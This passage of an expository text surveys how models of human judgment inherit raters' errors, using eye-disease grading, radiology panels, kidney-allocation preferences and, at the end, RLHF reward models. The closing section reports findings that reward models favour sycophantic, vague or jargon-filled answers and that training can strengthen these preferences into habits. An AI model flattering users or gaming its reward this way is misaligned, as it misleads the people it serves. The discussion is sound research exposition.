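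Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures could arise if the student's own limitation adds 2 to the error it inherits from its supervisor. If the student inherits 1 of the supervisor's 5 and filters out the other 4, its error is 3. If it inherits 4 and filters out 1, its error is 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

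By the same reasoning, a large network that replaces a linear formula loses less of the judge's knowledge but usually filters out fewer of the judge's mistakes. Whether the network is the better choice depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Li and Cai's equations do not strictly cover retraining a whole network, which is not linear, but the experiments on error patterns support the same conclusion.

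Li and Cai prove that comparing supervisors with one another cannot, in general, measure the inherited part of the error, however many unlabelled examples are available. If three examiners all mark one point too high, their marks look exactly like those of three accurate examiners who read slightly better essays. Comparing their marks reveals only how the examiners differ from one another.

Only labels from a better source can reveal the error the supervisors share, but a few may be enough. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number of labels needed to choose how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many quantities remain unknown, which is always fewer than the number of supervisors. With five supervisors, a researcher must estimate at most four quantities, however large the student model is.

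## Grading eye disease: quick grades, averaged grades and grades reached by discussion

Doctors who screen diabetic patients for eye disease have judged the same photographs both quickly and after deliberation. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye as showing no disease or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease, the most advanced stage. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared single doctors' grades, majority votes, and the grades specialists reached by discussing every disagreement.

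### Three ways to grade a photograph

The main test used 1,813 photographs from about 1,000 patients. Three retina specialists first graded every photograph independently. They then discussed each one they had disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted the same grade, a process called adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs independently but did not join the discussions.

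All three specialists had agreed to the final grade, so it is a reasonable substitute for each one's considered judgment. The older studies generally lacked such a measure. The specialists said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

The discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs, about 6% of the total, and raised it on 97 of those. Clinics commonly refer patients with moderate disease or worse. Individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of these cases, and their majority vote had caught 88%. False alarms occurred on about 1% of the other photographs.

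### Misses that averaging did not remove

If each doctor's misses fell on different photographs, a majority vote would remove most of them. The table covers the 335 photographs graded as showing some disease after discussion, and shows how often the doctors called them healthy. The last column shows the rate expected if each doctor missed a random 25% of these photographs. For the panel of six, that rate depends on how a three-three tie is counted.

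| Graders | Disease missed | Expected if misses were random |
|---|---|---|
| Single doctors | 20–30% | 25% |
| Majority of three specialists | 24% | 16% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 26% | 16% |
| Majority of all six | 27% | 4–17% |

Averaging hardly helped, and six doctors did no better than three, so the doctors must have been missing disease in many of the same photographs. The pattern is weaker for moderate disease or worse, where majorities of three missed about as many cases as they would have if each doctor had missed cases at random.

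This gives a rough measurement of b(x), the recurring shift in a quick judgment. The majority grade of all six doctors was too low by about half a step on average for the 125 photographs that the specialists finally graded as mild, and by 0.4 of a step for the 144 they graded as moderate. A majority of six still contains some noise, and these figures capture only the errors that doctors share.

A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade and recorded the likely reason for each difference. The most common reason, in 69 cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that may be the only sign of mild disease. Another 39 cases involved artefacts, such as marks left by dust on the camera. In 33 of these, the ophthalmologists had graded too high, apparently mistaking an artefact for disease.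 Dust on a lens leaves the same mark on many photographs, so it can cause the same error repeatedly.

Some of the gap came from the grading scale. The official definitions were unclear in places, for example on whether a photograph with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The specialists settled on more precise definitions as they talked. The grades they reached in these cases therefore partly reflect a decision about what the terms should mean, which they could not have found by studying the photograph alone.

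Specialists grading alone err in different directions for different diseases. *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* compares five specialists' independent grades of 300 photographs with their final consensus. For diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer, the specialists missed the disease in 45 of the 225 grades where the consensus found it, and raised false alarms in 6 of the other 1,275. For glaucoma damage, they missed 14 of 230 and raised 94 false alarms in 1,270. A correction that makes every grade more severe would therefore help with diabetic retinopathy but make glaucoma grades worse.

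In *Fake news, fast and slow*, the psychologists Bago, Rand and Pennycook found a similar one-sided gap within the same people. Participants judged news headlines quickly, then reconsidered them at leisure. They believed false headlines more in their quick answers than in their considered ones, but their belief in true headlines did not differ.

### Modelling the doctors one at a time

Quick grades are also very noisy. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used data in which two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who saw the same photograph again later repeated the first grade only 70.7% of the time. So doctors disagreed with their own earlier grades about two-thirds as often as they disagreed with each other.

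Guan and colleagues had 126,522 training photographs, each graded by a few of 54 doctors. The usual approach is to average the grades each photograph received and train a network on the average. They instead trained a network with 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the other doctors. The outputs share all the earlier layers, which process the image, but each is trained only on photographs graded by the doctor or group it represents. To grade a new photograph, the network averages the 31 outputs' predictions.

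They then gave the models of individual doctors different weights. For each training photograph, they combined the predictions of the models whose doctors had not graded it, and adjusted the weights to bring the combined prediction closer to the grades given by the doctors who had. A model gets more weight if it predicts other doctors' grades well, or if its errors differ from those of the other models.

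The test set was 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had adjudicated. None of the doctors who graded the test photographs supplied grades for training.

| Method | Photographs given the wrong grade |
|---|---|
| Train on the average grade | 23.83% |
| Model each doctor, then average | 21.86% |
| Model each doctor, then take a weighted average | 20.58% |

The full method corrected about 115 photographs on balance, without training on any adjudicated grades. Letting the weights vary by photograph did not help further. An older method, which estimates each doctor's reliability and uses it to clean up the grades before training, barely improved on the plain average, with an error rate of 23.74%.

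Each of the 31 outputs is a model of a judge in Goldberg's sense, but with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. In Goldberg's study, though, the order of averaging and modelling would not have mattered. When every judge rates every case and the models are linear regressions, averaging the judges' models gives exactly the same model as fitting one to their average ratings.

The order matters here because each eye doctor saw only some of the photographs. Suppose a strict doctor calls borderline photographs moderate and a lenient one calls them mild. If each grades a different but similar borderline photograph, a network trained on average grades gets two different labels for the same kind of image. A network trained with each grade linked to the doctor who gave it can learn that the difference comes from the doctors. Guan and colleagues also give a more general reason, that predicting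 every doctor's answer forces the network to learn more from each photograph.

Under either explanation, the method can't correct errors that the doctors share. It gives more weight to doctors whose grades agree with other doctors' quick grades, so it could even lower a doctor's weight for being unusually good at spotting microaneurysms.

### A few considered grades among many quick ones

Krause and colleagues trained their network on about 1.67 million photographs with quick grades. Specialists adjudicated a further 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of that number. The researchers used the adjudicated grades to choose between versions of the network, for example when deciding how sharp the input images should be, and to set the cut-offs between grades, but not to set the network's weights.

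The choice of image size shows why this could matter. An earlier network used images 299 pixels wide, in which a microaneurysm might fill a single pixel or less. In images 779 pixels wide, it covers about seven. Krause and colleagues measured how well the network ranked photographs with any disease above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 when the network was tested against adjudicated grades, but by only about 0.01 when it was tested against the specialists' majority votes. A developer who had only majority votes might have decided that larger images weren't worthwhile, because a network that found a microaneurysm the doctors had missed would have been marked wrong.

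For moderate disease or worse, the final network scored 0.986 against adjudicated grades, up from 0.942 for the earlier network. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement, but they also used far more training photographs, larger images and a different network design. They would have to repeat the development with quick grades in place of the adjudicated ones to find out what the adjudicated grades contributed.

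The final network graded only 7 of the 125 mild cases as healthy, compared with 58 for the specialists' majority. It also graded 122 healthy photographs as diseased, compared with 9 for the specialists. The researchers had set the cut-offs to catch as much disease as possible. Moving the cut-offs is a simple way to offset a general tendency to grade too low, and a few thousand adjudicated photographs are plenty for setting four of them, but moving them does not make the network better at telling a diseased eye from a healthy one. Overall, the network agreed with the adjudicated grades about as well as a single doctor did, and less well than the specialists' majority.

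The best number of carefully considered labels to buy depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model on yes-or-no questions, first with weak labels and then with correct ones. They searched for the best mix of the two, assuming that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
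|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, the best mix splits the money roughly evenly between weak and correct labels. Using the correct labels on the questions where the model was least certain raised accuracy there from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error. The weak labels came from a small language model, so the exact proportions may not apply to labels from hurried people.

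They also depend on the kind of error. In a separate demonstration with handwritten digits, Guan and colleagues replaced 80% of the labels with random wrong ones and found that 60,000 labels with this error rate were about as useful as 1,000 correct ones. Adding labels doesn't make up for recurring errors in this way, because the new labels contain the same errors.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes more direct use of the considered labels. It works with chest X-rays that an automatic method had labelled in bulk, a small number of which experts then verified. The verified X-rays keep their automatic labels too, so comparing the two shows where the automatic labels are wrong. The article reports a significant improvement over earlier methods at diagnosing pneumonia.

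Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict people's slow judgments from mostly quick ones. Volunteers estimated the probability that a statement was true, then revised it twice as they got more time. Some statements required rough estimation, such as the claim that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. For these, volunteers had 15 seconds for the first answer and about four minutes in all. Other statements were claims by American politicians, which volunteers could research online for up to eight minutes.

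The researchers then withheld most of the slow judgments when training their programs. The table gives the average squared error of one of their best methods in predicting slow judgments that were not in its training data.

| Slow judgments kept for training | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| None (always predict 50%) | 0.138 | 0.137 |

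With 3% of the slow judgments, the method kept 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50% on the estimation questions, and about 70% on the political claims. These results are encouraging but weak evidence. The method pooled other people's answers to the same question, so it did not work on questions that nobody had answered. Evans and colleagues also warn that the data had serious flaws. In particular, the slow judgments differed less from the quick ones than they had hoped, and when the two are nearly the same, quick judgments are bound to look like a good substitute.

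### Does discussion only produce conformity?

When three doctors discuss a grade until they agree, they may agree because one of them is senior, stubborn or persuasive. The adjudicated grade would then be that doctor's quick judgment, accepted by the other two.

The eye specialists overturned the majority grade on 113 photographs after discussion, so they did not simply go along with the majority. One of them may still have dominated. The final grades were closer to one specialist's original grades than to those of the other two, with agreement scores of 0.91, 0.82 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That specialist could have been the most accurate or had the strongest personality, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

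A better test is to give the same images to two panels that never communicate. Pressure to conform would increase agreement within each panel but not between the panels. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, did this with 1,100 chest X-rays. The three radiologists on each panel graded alone, then exchanged anonymous written comments for up to two rounds. The table shows agreement on the same kind of scale, from 0 to 1.

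| Finding | Two single radiologists | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion clearly brought the panels closer on fractures and oedema. With fractures, one radiologist would point out a break the others had missed, and they could then see it themselves. A panel could get the same benefit without discussion by recording a fracture whenever at least one member reported it, which gave an agreement of 0.75. In another case, a radiologist in the minority persuaded the other two by measuring the heart's width against the chest's.

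On nodules, the panels agreed slightly less after discussion. One panel had got into the habit of answering "possibly" where the other said no. The two panels also discussed the same suspected collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions. So discussion seems to work best when somebody can point to evidence. Without much evidence, a panel may just develop its own conventions.

The results for eye disease are more reassuring. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs, four remotely and one in person. Each remote panel's agreement with the in-person panel was between 0.92 and 0.96.

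Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, found a majority vote slightly more repeatable than adjudication when they graded 129 eyes twice by each method. However, their adjudication didn't require readers to persuade each other, because a senior reader settled disagreements between two others. Repeatable grades can also be wrong, for example if the majority misses the same microaneurysm both times.

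For the same reason, agreement between separate panels cannot rule out a mistake that all the specialists learned in training. Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, is a likely example. It is hard to see in an ordinary photograph, so screeners look for yellowish deposits near the centre instead. Krause's specialists found, when grading this condition, that some of them had been counting deposits further out than the protocol allowed, and they agreed to follow it.

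But the deposits are a poor guide to swelling of the retina. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, checked diagnoses made from photographs against scans that measure the thickness of the retina. Three retina specialists detected 82% to 85% of the swollen retinas but correctly cleared only 45% to 50% of those without swelling. A network trained on about 6,000 photographs, with labels taken from the scans, detected 85% and correctly cleared 80%. The photographs evidently contained information that the specialists weren't using, and people who all look for the same deposits probably wouldn't have found it through discussion.

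## Allocating kidneys: modelling moral judgments that have no recorded outcome

Researchers who model decisions about which patient should receive a kidney can check the model only against people's own judgments. A hospital can record how long the recipient lived, but not whether it was right to prefer a young patient to an old one, or a parent to someone without children. By contrast, scans of the retina eventually showed that specialists were misreading photographs.

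### Turning choices into weights

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's moral judgments to break the ties.

The researchers asked 100 people online which patient attributes an allocation policy should consider and which it should not. The most popular attributes to consider were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. The combinations made eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people then chose who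 should get the kidney in every pair. These participants took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds a pair.

The Bradley-Terry model converts such choices into a score p for each kind of patient. The probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers patient i to patient j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and one who drank heavily scored 0.103. The model therefore predicts that 1/1.103, or 91%, of participants would choose the light drinker. In a simpler version, each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed amount: about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for the cancer. Past heavy drinking counted against a patient more than a past cancer did. The published table seems to list some of these scores against the wrong patients, so the multipliers given here are the ones that fit the participants' choices.

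Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of a kidney exchange 20 times. Without the scores, the algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient. With the scores as tie-breakers, it matched top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as bottom-ranked ones, while the overall share matched stayed about the same. Nearly all the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same results, so the size of the drinking penalty mattered little beyond its effect on the ranking.

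The researchers did not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They thought a real exchange should also consult doctors, patients and donors. They also warned that people often have biases they reject. Leaving race out of the patient descriptions can reduce these biases but not fully remove them.

### The same question ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answers on different days. Participants answered 60 questions about who should receive a kidney in each session, and completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours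 and obesity.

The researchers defined stability as how often a person picked the patient they usually picked, so the minimum is 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on three easy questions and 86% to 88% on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people answered all six questions the same way every time. Given the averages and the spread between people, I estimate that two answers by the same person to the same controversial question would match about 80% of the time.

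Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one question, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. They changed their answers most when a model of their choices gave the two patients similar scores. Some of these changes may reflect indifference rather than error, since a person who sees two patients as equally deserving can reasonably choose either. Close calls are also the most informative about a person's priorities. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that methods for picking the most informative next question depend on assumptions that may fail for moral preferences.

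Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. For a simulated judge who always followed one rule, the models agreed on only 88.6%, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. The researchers took the difference between these figures as evidence that people change their decision rule between sessions. But random errors would also reduce agreement between the session models, even if the rule stayed the same.

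Models of different people made the same prediction 73.4% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person built from different sessions. This comparison probably understates how distinct people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the same-person models each used only one.

The group later interviewed 20 members of the public about how they reach these decisions (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Half used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express, such as considering whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Six were unsure of their judgments. While explaining their reasoning, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One of these four first said that working hours should be irrelevant, then began to treat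 them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built people's simplifying rules into the model. It first learns how a person simplifies each feature, for example by applying a cut-off, and then combines the simplified features to predict a choice. These models predicted kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier ones. They preserve more of a person's reasoning than a weighted sum does, but the method does not distinguish rules the person would defend from those they would be embarrassed by.

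### Correcting the judge

A transplant surgeon described being woken at 3 a.m. and having only minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, suggest training an AI system on such a surgeon's choices in hundreds of hypothetical cases. The surgeon would still decide, but would have a reason to reconsider if the system's prediction differed from their choice.

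They want the system to predict what the surgeon would say if informed, rational and impartial. They would first survey people about which features should and should not count, clarify the list and test it on new people. Next they would ask participants to choose between patients whom different features favour, and fit a model to each participant's choices. They then propose ways to correct the model:

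| Fault in the judgments | Proposed correction | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Fit a model to many choices | None for random slips |
| Ignorance | Predict the choice an informed person would make | Choices made with different amounts of information |
| Confusion | Predict the choice in a simpler presentation | Choices with, say, three, six and nine features shown |
| Bias | Leave out features people reject, and adjust for indirect effects | People's views on what should count, and data on the groups affected |

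Judgmental bootstrapping corrects only random slips. Effects of wording and question order are systematic, so correcting even those requires showing people several versions of each question. A separate advantage of hypothetical cases is that the surgeon can answer them when rested, which improves the judgments before anyone fits a model.

The other corrections are harder. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of them, and they admit that confusion can be difficult to tell from a sensible response to context. For example, a surgeon might give less weight to a patient's five children after learning that the patient was convicted of child abuse. The weight on children would then change as the surgeon saw more features, but not because the surgeon was confused.

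Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that these corrections do not impose an outside standard, because people already criticise one another for ignorance and bias. The general principle is fair, but people disagree about what counts as a bias. In the group's preliminary surveys, most participants thought alcohol abuse before diagnosis should affect who gets a kidney. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed insisted on holding patients responsible for past behaviour, while others objected to penalising past choices.

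### A penalty kept and a scruple lost

Suppose a woman gives patients one point for every five years of life a transplant would add. When she answers quickly, she also takes off two points for past heavy drinking. On reflection she rejects that penalty, because she regards addiction as an illness.

Patient A would gain 20 years of life from a kidney and used to drink heavily. Patient B would gain 15 years and has no history of heavy drinking. The judge's considered scores are 4 for A and 3 for B, so she should choose A. Her quick scores are 2 for A and 3 for B. If the probability of each choice follows a standard logistic curve, that one-point lead means her quick answers favour B 73% of the time and A 27%.

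A model fitted to thousands of her quick answers will learn her penalty for drinking very accurately and choose B every time. It removes the slips that sometimes led her to the answer she would endorse. Leaving drinking out of the model would solve the problem, as long as no other feature acted as a proxy for it, but nothing in her quick answers shows that it should be left out.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that in 30 of 1,000 comparisons, one of the patients once gave a kidney to a stranger, and the woman sincerely believes that such a patient should always come first. The model's features do not include past donation. In about half of these 30 comparisons, the other features already favour the former donor, so her belief changes the right answer in the remaining 15 or so.

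If she also slips on 10% of all questions, the model will disagree with her about 112 times, roughly 98 times because of slips and 14 because of the scruple. Adding the scruple to the model would raise its accuracy from 88.8% to 90%, a difference a researcher could easily dismiss. Even if past donation were on the list, a session of 60 questions would include it only about twice, and a fitting method that favours simple models might well leave it out.

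Asking her the 112 disputed questions again would help. Only about 10 of the slips would recur, compared with 12 of the answers based on the scruple. After a third round, about 1 slip and 11 of the answers based on the scruple would remain, and a researcher could ask her what those cases had in common. But repetition would not reveal the drinking penalty, because the model already reproduces it.

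### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

A second person might give exactly the same quick answers as this woman but stand by the drinking penalty after careful thought. The penalty comes entirely from a recurring shift in the woman's case and entirely from considered judgment in the second person's, but quick answers can't distinguish the two because they show only their sum.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher whose reviews of bootstrapping appear above.) They describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from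 R. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he or she does.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
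- The person wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these accounts needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two more. A realistic account would also have to describe the person's biases and their strength, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that it must be more complex. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any account also produces another that fits equally well and is about as simple.

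They consider several possible solutions. Measuring complexity differently, for instance by a program's running time, does not help, because absurd explanations can be efficient too. Examining the person's brain might help. In their example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that he will. Someone could tell which from the program she runs, but only if they already knew what its variables stood for. Finding the equivalent variables in a brain is also a hard problem.

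The remaining reply is to assume something about how people's wants relate to their behaviour. Some earlier researchers assumed particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the preferences. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts by assuming that the person is roughly rational and then adjusts. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong, so people must share some such assumptions.

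Ranking the considered answer of the woman with the drinking penalty above her quick one requires an assumption, because both answers are behaviour. The assumption seems reasonable, and most people would probably accept it about themselves. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's views of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so a researcher who relies on reflection should check that people give the same answer when they reflect again.

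### Scoring a model against the person

Asking people the same questions twice at least shows how predictable their answers are. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this method to score AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks.

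In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about a person and tries to answer as that person would. The table shows how often different predictions matched people's first answers to 150 survey questions.

| Prediction | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
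| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers as well | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The study's first version reported 85% accuracy for the interview simulations. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' rate of agreement with people divided by people's own consistency. Such ratios can make a model look more accurate than it is. Always giving the most common answer would score 75% (59.3/79.5) without any knowledge of the individual. The best Claude simulation closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency.

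A model can predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, as with Rorer's simulated judges, so a person's consistency is not an upper limit on the model's accuracy. If every question had two options and people's answers were equally noisy on each, people who matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time would be giving their usual answer 88% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would then be right 88% of the time.

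The simulations predicted attitudes well, but in the money games their predictions were no closer than guessing the average choice for everyone. Evidently, one cannot predict how people will behave with money at stake from a detailed account of their lives and opinions.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations matched specific individuals or only a typical person. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the simulations used the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. Researchers who model moral judgments should run a similar check, because a model could score well overall while missing every unusual moral view a person holds.

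None of these scores would reveal the drinking penalty, because if a person makes the same mistake in both sessions, a simulation that repeats it is scored as correct. To detect such mistakes, researchers need answers the person has revised after reflection, and they must keep some of those answers out of the model's training data.

In such a test, people would judge a set of cases quickly, then judge them again later with more time, more information and a chance to argue for each side. The researchers would count how often the quick answers and the model's answers matched the revised ones. On the pair of patients described above, the woman's quick answers would match 27% of the time and the model's never would, even though the model predicts her quick answers as well as possible.

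Asking people to endorse or reject the model's answers would take less work, but it could influence their judgments. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the nature and source of feedback affected people's kidney choices. Researchers could reduce this risk by showing the model's answer beside the person's own earlier one without saying which is which.

Asking people to confirm each choice is not enough to make their answers consistent. Boerstler and colleagues did this in their larger study, and participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated questions. Yet on the controversial ones, they went against their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time.

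## Reward models: training AI against a model of its human raters

AI companies use models of human judgment on a much larger scale than any hospital or army has. To turn a language model into a useful assistant, a company typically asks people which of two answers from the model they prefer, over many pairs of answers. It then fits a neural network, called a reward model, to those choices. The reward model scores any answer, and the company trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

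### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Freedman and colleagues applied to kidney patients. For AI answers, researchers usually write it with a score r that can be negative. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to C. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithms, 1.39 and 0.41, are the gaps between the scores. A therefore scores 1.79 above C, so the formula predicts that 86% of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody compared the two.

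A network takes the question and the answer as input and outputs the score r. For each recorded choice, training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The size of the push is the probability the network gave to the opposite choice. If it gave the rater's choice a 27% chance, the push is 0.73, and if it gave that choice a 95% chance, the push is 0.05.

Training a reward model is judgmental bootstrapping. Just as Goldberg fitted formulas to psychologists' ratings without using the diagnoses, a company fits a reward model to raters' choices without recording whether the answers were true or helped anyone. The fitting differs in two ways. A reward model usually pools the judgments of many raters, as Franglen's admissions program did, and it usually starts out as a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

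Slips and biases affect the scores differently. If 80% of raters prefer A to B but raters press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, A wins only 74% of them, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Given enough comparisons, random slips of this kind never reverse the order. But if most raters prefer the longer answer only when they are in a hurry, the reward model will still score it higher.

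### How often raters and models agree

People's choices between AI answers are very noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices where they had called one answer much better, but only 59% where they had called it slightly better. (They could also answer "about the same", which presumably counted as a change.)

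Experts do not agree much better with one another. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. A model trained on the experts' choices picked the report they preferred in 65.7% of new pairs.

The article treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any such model, but the bound could be as high as 83%. If all the pairs were equally clear, a model that always gave the more popular answer would match a single expert 83% of the time, by the same calculation as for people's repeated survey answers. The bound is 71.4% only if experts all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. It is probably somewhere in between, since the experts agreed more on law than on the arts.

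Reward models also differ in how well they predict human choices. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on 891 pairs in which people had picked a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner in about 75% of the pairs and a public one in about 62%. Both did best on mathematics, where answers are often either right or wrong.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models match people's ratings less well when two answers are of similar quality or when raters disagree. Some of the drop for answers of similar quality is arithmetic, since correlations fall when cases differ little, as happened among Oregon's admitted students. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar drop for labels produced by a language model with human guidance, which matched human-verified choices on 87% of uncontroversial pairs but only 77% of pairs that people might dispute.

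### Length, flattery and jargon

Agreement rates don't show which errors a reward model has kept. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that answer length sways people's choices and that raters systematically reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It also lists biases found in reward models, including a preference for overconfident answers.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy by adding a right or wrong suggested answer to the user's question and measuring how often each model still preferred the correct reply. All five showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with the user, though the four newer models did much better than the older one.

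*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with people's on answers altered to be longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon. The models favoured flattering answers about as much as people did. Their preferences on structure were also fairly close to people's, with a miscalibration of about 15%. They favoured vague and jargon-filled answers much more than people did, with miscalibration above 50%.

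The results for jargon and vagueness can't be explained by copying alone. A reward model evidently has errors of its own, perhaps because technical words often accompany good answers in the training data and the network counts them as a good sign everywhere. Its score for an answer x is therefore closer to

c(x) + b(x) + m(x)

where c(x) is the raters' considered judgment, b(x) is the shift they share when judging quickly, and m(x) is the model's own error. Fitting has removed most of the noise but added m(x).

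Even some apparent noise can end up in b(x). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers bias that comes from a rater's temporary state. If tired people generally prefer the more agreeable answer, averaging thousands of tired raters will preserve that preference, even though tiredness comes and goes and its effects may look random.

Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. A company usually trains the assistant to maximise its average score minus a penalty λK, where K is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

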